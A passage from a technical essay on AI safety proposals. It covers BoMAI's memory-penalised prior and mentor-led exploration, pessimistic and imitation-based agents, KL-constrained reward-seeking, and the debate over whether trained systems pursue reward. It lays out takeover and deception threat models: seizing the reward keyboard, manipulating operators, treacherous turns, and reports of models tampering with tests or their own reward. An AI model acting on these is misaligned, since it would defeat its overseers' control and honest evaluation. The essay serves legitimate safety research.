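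The other change is to the prior, which penalises memory. Each world-model is a machine with a limited memory that it can use at any time and an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes. Cohen and colleagues give a world-model ν the weight

$$w(\nu)\propto\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}$$

Here ℓ is the number of cells in the limited memory, S is the number of internal states the machine has, and N_S is the number of possible machines with that many states. The fraction gives simpler machines more weight. β lies between 0 and 1, and each extra cell multiplies the weight by β. If β is 1/2, a model that needs 30 more cells than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight.

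A model in which reward is what the operator types can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Between episodes, when its memory is unlimited, it can compute what happened outside. The memory-cell model has to output each reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what will happen outside after the operator leaves. Its limited memory therefore has to represent the people and machines outside as well as the operator. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to favor the first model because it uses less memory.

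### Exploration by a human mentor

Agents that explore thoroughly enough eventually try everything. Cohen remarked in 2019 that such an agent would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code". BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses all of BoMAI's actions for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over in episode i is

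$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

IG is the expected information gain, which measures how much BoMAI expects an episode with the mentor to change its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The designers choose the constant η. Suppose an episode with the mentor would settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. The expected gain is then 1 bit, and with η at 0.5 the probability that the mentor takes control is 50 per cent. Once BoMAI is 99 per cent sure which hypothesis is true, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits and the probability falls to 4 per cent.

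Two theorems describe how this works out, provided that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are both among BoMAI's hypotheses. The first limits exploration over BoMAI's whole life:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\ \le\ \frac{\eta\cdot \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

Ent(w) is BoMAI's total uncertainty at the start, which the prior keeps finite, and the denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's policy and the true world. The proof works because BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn and is expected to learn some of it in each episode with the mentor, so the probability of exploring must shrink towards zero. However, BoMAI may never stop calling on the mentor entirely. If the probabilities were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares would add up to only about 1.64, but the mentor would still return infinitely often. The limit can also be very large. If the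 two prior weights are each 2 to the power −1,000, it contains a factor of 2 to the power 2,000.

The second theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. Cohen and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that it will do far better, because people don't learn everything they could from what they observe. Given enough data about cancer, they suggest, BoMAI might propose research that the mentor would never have thought of.

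### When ambition ends

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if its rewards correspond to some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on events outside the room caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with such a model is "unambitious", meaning that it expects no additional reward from changing the world outside the room. The definition doesn't restrict what the agent does to the operator.

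The safety theorem depends on what the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption. Among world-models that predict accurately enough, every one that isn't benign must use more memory than the true model. Given this assumption,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the chosen world-model is always benign}\big]=1$$

For any small number δ, the designers can therefore choose a β that makes BoMAI permanently unambitious, sooner or later, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof has three steps:

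1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts accurately.
2. If β is small, the chosen model will very probably end up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and found the narrowest neural network that scored above the median on each. The networks were 8 to 24 units wide for the three smallest tasks, which have two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for the two largest, which have 24 variables each. This suggests that larger systems take more memory to model, but the assumption is about two models of the same room, one of which also covers the world outside. Cohen and colleagues say they found no data on that comparison and don't claim to have settled the matter.

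The two models may also differ less than the assumption requires. The operator thinks about the outside world while sitting in the room, so a model that predicts the operator's replies already has to represent some of that world. David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised this point against the 2019 version, which penalised computing time instead of memory. Cohen answered that the operator wouldn't imagine every outside event that matters, so a model of the outside would still need some extra computation. The same answer applies to memory, but nobody knows how much extra memory such a model would need.

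### The unproved early period

The treacherous turn is a worry about capable agents. BoMAI's theorem covers the agent once it is capable, but not during its early episodes. An agent that did terrible harm in one of its first thousand episodes and none afterwards would still satisfy the theorem.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano said he thought safety in the limit was easier to prove than it looked, because the proof assumes that nothing irreversible happens first. If BoMAI acts on a false prediction about its memory and doesn't receive the expected reward, the model that made the prediction loses weight. BoMAI could therefore make only a limited number of such attempts, even without a special prior. Cohen replied that he had wanted a design whose eventual safety didn't depend on dangerous behaviour along the way.

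The memory penalty offers some protection from the start. Suppose that all the models using more memory than the true one together have less than a thousandth of its prior weight. By a standard inequality, the chance that any of them ever becomes the most heavily weighted model, in any episode, is then at most 1 in 1,000. But a model can use little memory because it is inaccurate, and the assumption doesn't rule out that such a model gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside the room.

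Reducing β makes eventual safety more certain, but it can also delay that safety by making this gap last longer. Suppose the true model needs a million more memory cells than a crude one, and the two are otherwise equally simple. With β at 1/2, the true model overtakes the crude one only after its better predictions have provided a million bits of evidence in its favor. With β at 1/1,024, it needs ten million bits.

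For the early period, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* offers an informal argument that it calls "hand-waving". The argument is that BoMAI will quickly see evidence that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

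The claim about the door is plausible if the operators teach things in the right order. After 20 episodes in which the door opened early and only zeros followed, a model that predicts otherwise could fit the data only by treating all 20 as exceptions. But BoMAI could learn a lot about the outside from text. If the operators gave it an encyclopaedia in the first episode and didn't open the door early until the fiftieth, it might learn about laboratories before it learned what happens when the door opens early. The cancer data that would make BoMAI useful would also describe hospitals, companies and people.

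The lesson about the door also doesn't refute the memory-cell hypothesis, which predicts the same zeros because the computer stores zeros. The two hypotheses differ only on whether changing the stored numbers later would change the reward. The operators can't refute the memory-cell hypothesis by changing some numbers as a demonstration, because BoMAI learns from the stored history, and the altered rewards would support that hypothesis. The safety theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and the operators' only defense against this hypothesis is the memory penalty.

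Cohen suggested in 2019 that the mentor could also control a fixed number of episodes at the start. This would give BoMAI time to learn before it chose any actions, but there would still be a period when it acted without the guarantee. BoMAI can't become reliably accurate about the results of its own behaviour until it starts to act, so a longer apprenticeship also delays the guarantee. Cohen thought that during this period BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it was confused. He couldn't think of a dangerous world-model that was likely to be BoMAI's leading one at that stage. He gave little weight to this failure, since it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell problem.

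### From "benign" to "unambitious"

Cohen's 2019 post originally claimed that BoMAI was benign in the limit. Wei Dai objected that this wasn't what "benign" ordinarily means, because BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen explained that he meant an agent with no goals outside the room, and that he intended the word to suggest "not existentially dangerous". Dai thought even that claimed too much, since what BoMAI did to the operator could have powerful effects outside the room.

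In May 2019 Cohen replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the title. He still suspected that BoMAI would be benign throughout its life, but he had proved only that it would eventually be unambitious. The papers still use "benign" as the technical term for world-models. BoMAI could satisfy the theorem and still harm its operator by manipulating them, so it might not be benign in the everyday sense.

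Dai gave an example of how ending the episode when the operator leaves can distort BoMAI's answers. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would end the episode by leaving for hospital. If 50 steps remained, each worth 0.8 units of reward, BoMAI would lose 40 units by answering honestly. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can be trusted only with tasks that the operator can judge without leaving. On difficult questions, BoMAI therefore learns to give answers that sound right.

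Christiano considered this the main practical weakness. He expected people who relied on such answers to fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen hoped that operators could improve the answers over many sessions. For example, a cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and come back better able to spot a bad one. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question before the operator. Both lose if the door opens early. Dai doubted that this would prevent manipulation, because a losing agent could accuse its opponent of manipulating the operator and tell the operator to stop listening to it.

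Dai's larger worry was about side-effects that BoMAI did not intend. It might persuade the operator of a worldview that implies being generous to BoMAI, and the operator might then spread that worldview to others. Dai thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that something like this, or hypnosis, would be the best way to earn reward if the episodes and answers were long enough. He argued that persuasive bad ideas could permanently damage humanity's prospects without anyone taking over the world.

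Cohen replied that BoMAI wouldn't be trying to produce any effect outside the room, and that something as surprising as a global catastrophe seldom happens unless somebody is aiming at it. He also thought the operators could correct manipulation by trial and error. For example, a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with no power except to end the episode. Dai answered that each correction also gives BoMAI another chance to find a catastrophic kind of manipulation. If each new kind had a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic, abandoning the design after the first would carry a 5 per cent risk, while fixing it and continuing through 20 kinds would carry a 64 per cent risk. Cohen wasn't persuaded, because he thought the risk from each kind was very low.

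Another commenter argued that BoMAI is safe because its operator is easy to manipulate. BoMAI would never do anything harder than manipulating the operator, so it would have no need to break out of the room. If operators became harder to fool, escape would become more attractive by comparison. Cohen disagreed because, if the room is secure, nothing outside it can raise the episode's reward. If the room isn't secure, better-trained operators could make BoMAI both more useful and more dangerous.

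### Simulated civilisations in the room

Cohen paid for the best criticisms, and his largest prize, $120, went to Dai for a version of the argument about civilisations inside short programs. Simulating the operator's physics exactly would take an enormous amount of computation, and the 2019 prior penalised slow models, so the leading model would be a fast approximation. Writing out such an approximation might take many bits, but specifying intelligent beings with their own reasons to discover it might take only a few. Once their program became the leading model, they could make BoMAI manipulate the operator on their behalf.

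Cohen replied that these beings must use some method of prediction, and that a program that used the same method without them would be faster. Dai answered that this program might also be much longer, and that its extra speed might not make up for its length. Christiano pointed out that the prior didn't count computation a program did in advance, so the penalty on slow models would have no effect for an extremely long time. Cohen, who had earlier put the chance that such beings would control the leading model at about one in five, conceded the point. He changed the prior, then replaced it in 2020 with the penalty on memory.

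The memory penalty penalises simulating a civilisation during an episode, but not between episodes. The simulated beings could work out their predictions between episodes and store them compactly in the limited memory. Cohen and colleagues count a world-model as non-benign if its rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in our world, so their assumption has to cover programs like this one. They justify the assumption by arguing that modelling the world outside the room takes extra space during an episode, but that doesn't obviously hold for such a program.

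Such a program loses weight each time it makes a false prediction that BoMAI can check, so it can interfere in this way only a limited number of times. One commenter described a program that might never lose weight like this. Suppose BoMAI can give three answers, which would earn 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the mentor would give the first. The program predicts the first two rewards correctly but predicts that the third answer will earn nothing. BoMAI gives the second answer and receives the reward it expected. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever tries the third, so the false prediction is never checked, even though it determined which answer the operator heard.

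Cohen answered that a program which picks answers for their effects outside has to work out those effects, and that the prior penalises this extra work. In the current design, this argument holds only if the program has to do that work during the episode and can't do it with less memory than the true model needs.

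## Do caution or imitation of people keep the agent benign?

BoMAI's safety theorem doesn't cover its early episodes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose safety guarantee starts with its first action and doesn't need a sealed room. The agent assumes the worst about anything new, and it has a mentor that can act in its place, either a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. In other designs, the agent relies on the mentor more directly, by imitating a trusted person or staying close to what that person would do.

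### Planning for the worst

The pessimistic agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a chosen share β of the total, say 95 per cent. It scores each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these worlds is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the best score:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

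Here V is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and M with superscript β is the set of worlds the agent has kept.

An agent like this has little reason to explore, so the mentor explores instead. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, favouring the more probable ones, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own best score by more than a random margin, the agent hands control to the mentor for that step. For example, if the agent's score is 0.5, the mentor's is 0.9 and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of a handover is 20 per cent. The agent also hands over control whenever every plan has a worst-case score of zero.

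### Two worlds and an untried action

Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent considers two world-models: a satisfaction model, in which reward tracks how satisfied the operator is, and a keyboard model, in which reward is whatever number anyone types. Both fit the history, because only the operator has ever touched the keyboard. As in the earlier examples, honest work is worth 80, lasting control is worth 100 and a small test reduces reward by 1. The agent gives the keyboard model a 90 per cent probability and the satisfaction model 10 per cent.

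| Plan | Keyboard model | Satisfaction model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Seize the keyboard | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Test first, then decide | 99 | 79 | 97 | 79 |

AIXI averages over the models, so it runs the test. With β at 95 per cent, the pessimistic agent keeps both models and continues working. Even a test that loses very little reward looks worse to it than working, because in the satisfaction world the test has no benefit. With β at 85 per cent, however, the agent keeps only the keyboard model and seizes the keyboard at once, without a test, so too little pessimism can make it more reckless than AIXI.

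An accident at the keyboard could refute the satisfaction model, too. Cohen and Hutter present this case only informally, and their theorem relies on a different world-model.

### Respecting precedent

For any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, such as the agent typing on the operator's keyboard, one of the agent's hypotheses is a copy of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy predicts exactly what the true world does, so no observation can make it less probable relative to the true world. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy, every action that would cause the event has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

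The copy resembles the punishing world in a dogmatic prior, but nobody has to write out the right action for every history. The agent's hypotheses already include such a copy for every event of the kind the theorem covers. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes event E for the first time, at any point in its life. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world, and c_E is the probability of the copy divided by that of the true world. If describing the event takes ten extra bits, c_E is about 1/1,024.

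The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the mentor controls the early steps until the agent gives the true world a probability of 10 per cent. To keep the risk from that ten-bit event below 1 per cent, the agent can ignore only about a millionth of its total probability. Without the mentor's early control, it could ignore only about 2 to the power −1,017 of the total if the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe.

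A weak AIXI behaves well because it lacks knowledge or means, but this restraint can hold even when the agent knows exactly how to take control and has all the equipment it needs. Nothing it has seen could refute the hypothesis that taking control would end its reward.

The guarantee about reward is weaker. The agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of a handover shrinks to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to outperform many human mentors, since people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. They prove this only for a toy case in which the mentor tosses a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. In that case, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

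### What caution costs

The coin example also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Someone watching the tosses would eventually become 99 per cent sure that the coin was biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every toss. The theorem guarantees that the agent won't take the last step to a new event, but the agent may still create a situation in which the mentor takes that step. Designers could count creating such a situation as an event too. But a program would have to be able to recognise it, and the longer the event's description, the more pessimistic the agent would have to be.

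The agent is also wary of good events that are unprecedented. If nobody has ever released a certain drug, the theorem applies whether the drug is a cure or a poison, and the mentor has to release it first. But if the mentor once edits the reward file while fixing a fault, editing that file is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem stops covering it. Like AIXI, the agent needs the true world to be among its hypotheses, and nobody can run it with a rich set of hypotheses.

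*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. If L is 1,000, an agent that earns 0.8 a step rejects a scheme that could earn 1 a step if it puts the chance of the scheme leading to −1,000 a step forever above about 1 in 5,000. A mentor takes over when the agent's best plan has an expected reward of −1 or less, and at random times so that the agent can learn.

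This version catches up with the best of several mentors at a known rate, and its safety bound doesn't get worse when the true world is complicated. It still needs a lot of the mentors' time. Under the schedule in its main theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone would give mentors about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step and a quarter around the billionth.

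### Imitating a person

A pure imitator predicts what a trusted person would do and does that, rather than maximising reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so a machine that did both would be an extremely poor imitator.

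Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that such an imitator would probably cause extinction. Most of these arguments involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals. One is Christiano's argument that civilisations inside short programs might pose as the person and then make a well-timed "mistake". Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from a range of important worlds, and that a program which picked from the same range without simulating the beings would be shorter. The reply is plausible, but nobody has calculated the lengths of the two programs. Avoiding extinction is also a much lower standard than being benign, since a good imitation of a dishonest person would be dishonest.

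*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of credible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If one model assigns 70 per cent to going left and 30 per cent to going right, and another assigns 50 per cent to each, the imitator goes left with probability 50 per cent, goes right with probability 30 per cent, and lets the person choose the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

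In one test, an imitator copied a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits once convinced that the choices no longer follow the right pattern. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The general theorems are much weaker. If the true model of the person starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and the imitator's caution setting α is 0.001, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the true model always stays in the credible set. As long as it does, the imitator never does anything the person would have no chance of doing. With two possible actions, however, the limit on requests for help would let the imitator ask at every step for about 500 billion steps, or more than 600 years at 25 steps a second. Requests eventually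 become rarer, but they may never stop.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's online post about this imitator, Christiano described a case that would need this much help. Suppose one of N models is right, and the others all predict the same catastrophic action at one decision. At every other decision, one of the wrong models causes a false alarm. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask for help at all N decisions. Cohen thought real data would rule out wrong models much faster, often half of them at a time. Christiano still saw a significant chance that treacherous models would together outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more, which would make the number of requests impractical.

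### Staying close to an imitator

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. Developers of language models therefore often combine the two approaches. They train a model to predict text written by people, then train it to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

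$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Here a ranges over possible sequences of actions, π(a) is the probability that the agent produces a sequence, and ρ(a) is the probability that the imitator produces it. The divergence is the average number of bits of evidence, over the whole sequence, that the agent and not the imitator was acting. It is infinite if the agent might do something the imitator would never do.

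Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this restraint can fail when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such an imitator gives some probability to the person behaving strangely in a situation nobody has seen before. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/1,024 to the person switching to some odd routine, and a probability very close to 1 to the routine continuing after the switch. An agent that makes the switch adds 10 bits of divergence, then can follow the routine for a million steps while adding almost no more.

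The proof constructs such a routine for any unprecedented event. For every model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until the event, so no earlier data can separate them, and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. The second model is longer by the number of bits needed to describe the reward rule, the event and a target level of reward, plus a small constant. If the difference is 200 bits, a lifetime limit above roughly 200 bits lets the agent pursue nearly maximal reward, even if it has to take control from people to get it.

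More training data barely helps, because it affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. The complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Hypotheses about what happens after a new event make the pessimistic agent hold back but let the reward-seeking agent act.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. They trained it to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the original model. The teacher earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more cheerful. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats (about 14 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (about 29 bits) in others.

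The teacher often stopped talking. An empty message from the teacher tended to bring an empty reply, which the rating program scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its allowance early and then stayed silent, which used little more. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat version 85 per cent.

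A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour that the original model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often, so the trained model probably diverged more from real people than from the original model that imitated them. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour to which an imitator still assigned some probability. It doesn't test the full theorem, because silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward, and it doesn't involve seizing control of anything.

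Cohen and colleagues propose measuring closeness to the cautious imitator of 2021 instead. If its credible set contains the true model of the person, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the person. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent sometimes has no permitted action and must ask for help. They expect it to be only moderately better than people, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

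Some later methods for language models use related ideas. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an answer from one of several models and tends to reject it if some of the others give it a low probability. If three models give an answer probabilities of 30, 30 and 0.1 per cent, the strictest setting that can still produce answers would accept it about once in every 200 times it was drawn. After a fixed number of rejections, the method gives no answer. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on deliberately pessimistic reward estimates did better without a closeness penalty, while one trained on ordinary estimates did much worse without it. AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation, plans to adapt Cohen's cautious agents to language models.

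### When each guarantee applies

| Design | Guarantee | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Probably never the first to cause a given event | From the first step, with a mentor on call |
| Pessimistic agent | Earns at least as much as the mentor | Only in the limit |
| Cautious imitator | Probably never does what the person never would | From the first step, with the person on call |
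| Reward-seeker close to an ordinary imitator | No reliable limit on harmful behaviour | Can fail at any simple new event |
| Reward-seeker close to a cautious imitator | Probably as close to the person as the designers require | From the first step, with the person on call |
| BoMAI | Probably unambitious | From some unknown episode onwards |

A guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use if a single mistake can be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, since even a tiny risk per step adds up over a long life.

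The mentor generally can't leave after a training period. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the rate of asking can approach zero as the planned lifetime grows. Cohen's results similarly assume that the agent's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy.

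A mentor may also be asleep or busy when the agent asks for help. Waiting is safe for an agent that books restaurants, but perhaps not for one driving a car. Christiano also suggested that many cautious systems might all stop to ask for help at once.

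## Does the argument hold for agents that only approximate AIXI?

Nobody can run AIXI, or the cautious agents that Cohen and Hutter proposed, with a rich set of hypotheses. Existing machines approximate AIXI at best, and most get their behaviour from training instead of an explicit search for reward. Such a machine might not take control of its reward in situations where AIXI would.

### Stuck on the first good answer

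In the 2013 online debate, the participant who trusted careful training accepted that AIXI would always find the most rewarding plan. But he expected realistic training methods to get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a very different one would do better. In his view, a young AI would first conclude that reward comes from doing what people want. It would then judge every new idea by that standard, including the idea of pressing its own reward button, which it would reject offhand. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't change this, because the AI would use its intelligence to do what people want. He thought developers should want training to get stuck in this way. He also expected it to happen naturally with most learning methods, because the easiest minimum to find can be so far from the best solution that the AI never gets there.

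The debate's main example was a robot arm that writes numbers on a blackboard while a trainer presses a button to reward primes. One side argued that after training, the robot has a model of the arm and the chalk, and a test for primes. It picks the movements that the model predicts will put more primes on the board. Pressing the button writes no primes, so the robot has no reason to press it. The other side replied that training continues, so if the arm knocks into the button, the reward strengthens whatever the robot just did. A robot that explores will probably hit a button within its reach.

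The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the robot hits the button before its habits settle. If an untrained robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the button in each training episode, the chance that it ever does so over 10,000 episodes is about 1 per cent. Meanwhile, each reward for a prime makes other behaviour less likely. The agents in the 2025 Zelda experiment got stuck in a similar way when they stopped exploring and kept delivering crystals. AIXI can work out what reward the button would bring without first pressing it by accident, once the programs it favours describe the button.

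### What reward does to a trained system

The modern form of this argument comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. He argues that training with rewards won't usually produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

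Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward changes the robot's neural network so that the computations that led the robot to do this become more likely in similar situations. Those computations were about rubbish, bins and arm movements. A computation about reward becomes more likely only if the robot was already using it to choose actions.

Later the robot learns what the button does. It predicts that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, and that it would then collect less rubbish. Its present aim is to collect rubbish, so it doesn't press the button. AIXI has no learned aim to protect in this way.

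Turner argues that training for high reward selects equally for agents that seek reward and agents that seek anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee maximum reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Cohen and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents that try everything.

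Turner accepts that AIXI itself would be dangerous, writing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. "Always" is too strong, since an AIXI might lack the means or have a prior that prevents it. Turner considers AIXI's danger irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

In 2023 he added that the essay covers methods such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world. He has since said that the lesson applies more widely, but not to systems that get most of their power from an explicit search for reward. Gwern, the writer who compared planners with trial-and-error learners, disagrees about how widely it applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at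 reward.

Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarks that a machine that doesn't want reward would probably still try to control the reward button, to stop people from changing its values. So even if Turner is right, a robot devoted to collecting rubbish could take the button from its operators, and it wouldn't be benign either.

Turner defended and revised his view in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models often cheat, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into their code. He classifies this as finding an unintended solution to the task, not pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

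But he gave up one of his arguments, which assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, when its aims were forming. Language models learn about reward from text before anyone starts rewarding them, so training can strengthen reward-seeking from the beginning. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect one to arise spontaneously. One commenter thought OpenAI's o3 model already wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, since it would tamper with testing code. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize its reward signal, but expected the trend to make trained systems unsafe for similar reasons.

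### The case for convergence

Wyeth (2026) argues in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that capable trained systems may come to resemble AIXI. He credits many of the ideas to Cohen but does not claim that Cohen agrees with all of them.

Wyeth first argues that future systems may receive rewards while they work, as AIXI does. Language models usually don't at present. But companies want systems that keep learning during jobs that last for weeks, and they will probably update such a system many times per job according to how well it is doing. A competent system could detect these updates, and developers might even show it its rewards.

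Second, Wyeth argues that by that stage, training will have pushed the system towards reward, and almost nothing else, across a huge range of tasks and several changes of training method. People worry about neural networks because they generalise well. He argues that if they do, they should generalise towards something like AIXI.

Turner considered part of this argument in 2022. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce reward-seeking, while only the first reinforces a habit that is useful only in mazes. But he noted that the same training selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

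A rough count of bits helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose a system learns 1,000 kinds of task, and describing a separate aim for each takes 20 bits, or 20,000 in total. If "get reward" takes 500 bits, a learner that favours simplicity will prefer it to the separate aims. But "do what the operators would approve of" might also take about 500 bits, and training can distinguish it from "get reward" only when someone rewards work the operators wouldn't approve of.

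AIXI would create such a case itself, as it did with the slip of paper over the camera, if it expected to gain more reward from the test than it lost. A system that already cares about approval has no reason to run that test. The argument for convergence is therefore stronger the more often graders make mistakes that a system can exploit. Nobody has measured how many such mistakes convergence would require.

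### Three ways a system could stop pursuing reward

Wyeth describes three scenarios in which a trained system that becomes superintelligent would pursue something else:

1. Developers stop updating the system when they put it to use. Whatever it pursued in training no longer makes sense, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable.
2. The system reflects on itself in a new way and stops caring about reward, perhaps because it realises that it is part of the physical world. It keeps earning reward so that nobody changes it, then strikes at the first promising chance.
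3. The system never cared about reward, only about something that went along with it. The two come apart when the year changes, a new president takes office or someone types a very strange prompt.

The second scenario is a treacherous turn by an agent quite unlike AIXI. In the first and third, the system's behavior can change before it is strong enough to take over. AIXI turns when a takeover has the highest expected reward, but a change of date could trigger the change in the third kind of system while people can still switch it off.

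After talking to Cohen, Wyeth takes the second scenario less seriously, and the third much less. He asks why a new date that could change what a system pursues wouldn't also ruin its abilities. This is a good reply to arbitrary changes of aim, but it is weaker when the false aim is a sensible one, such as collecting rubbish. Training corrects a false belief about how bins work because acting on it loses reward, but pursuing an aim that has always gone along with reward loses none, so the system could keep both the aim and its skills.

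Wyeth is unsure whether this is a real problem, but he doesn't want developers to assume it isn't. He considers a superintelligent system dangerous by default, whether it pursues reward or something else.

### Does AIXI hide the problem of wrong goals?

A commenter on Wyeth's essay objected that AIXI doesn't account for "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its trainers intended. AIXI's equation specifies its goal, so AIXI can't acquire a different one through training.

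Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn where its reward comes from. If its prior gives too much weight to a bad hypothesis, it might believe forever that reward comes from some absurd source. It would still maximise expected reward by its own estimate, but it could behave as if it had learned the wrong goal. Cohen added that people first thought of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, though he doesn't think it's a likely problem in highly advanced agents.

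The reply covers only some cases. If AIXI falsely believes that reward comes from clean floors, it will drop the belief as soon as a clean floor brings no reward. A trained robot that values clean floors for their own sake could see the same evidence and keep cleaning, because it wasn't cleaning to get reward. Wyeth admits that the distinction between goals and beliefs is fragile, and that AIXI leads him to think less about giving machines good values and more about controlling them.

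### The agent that played Pac-Man

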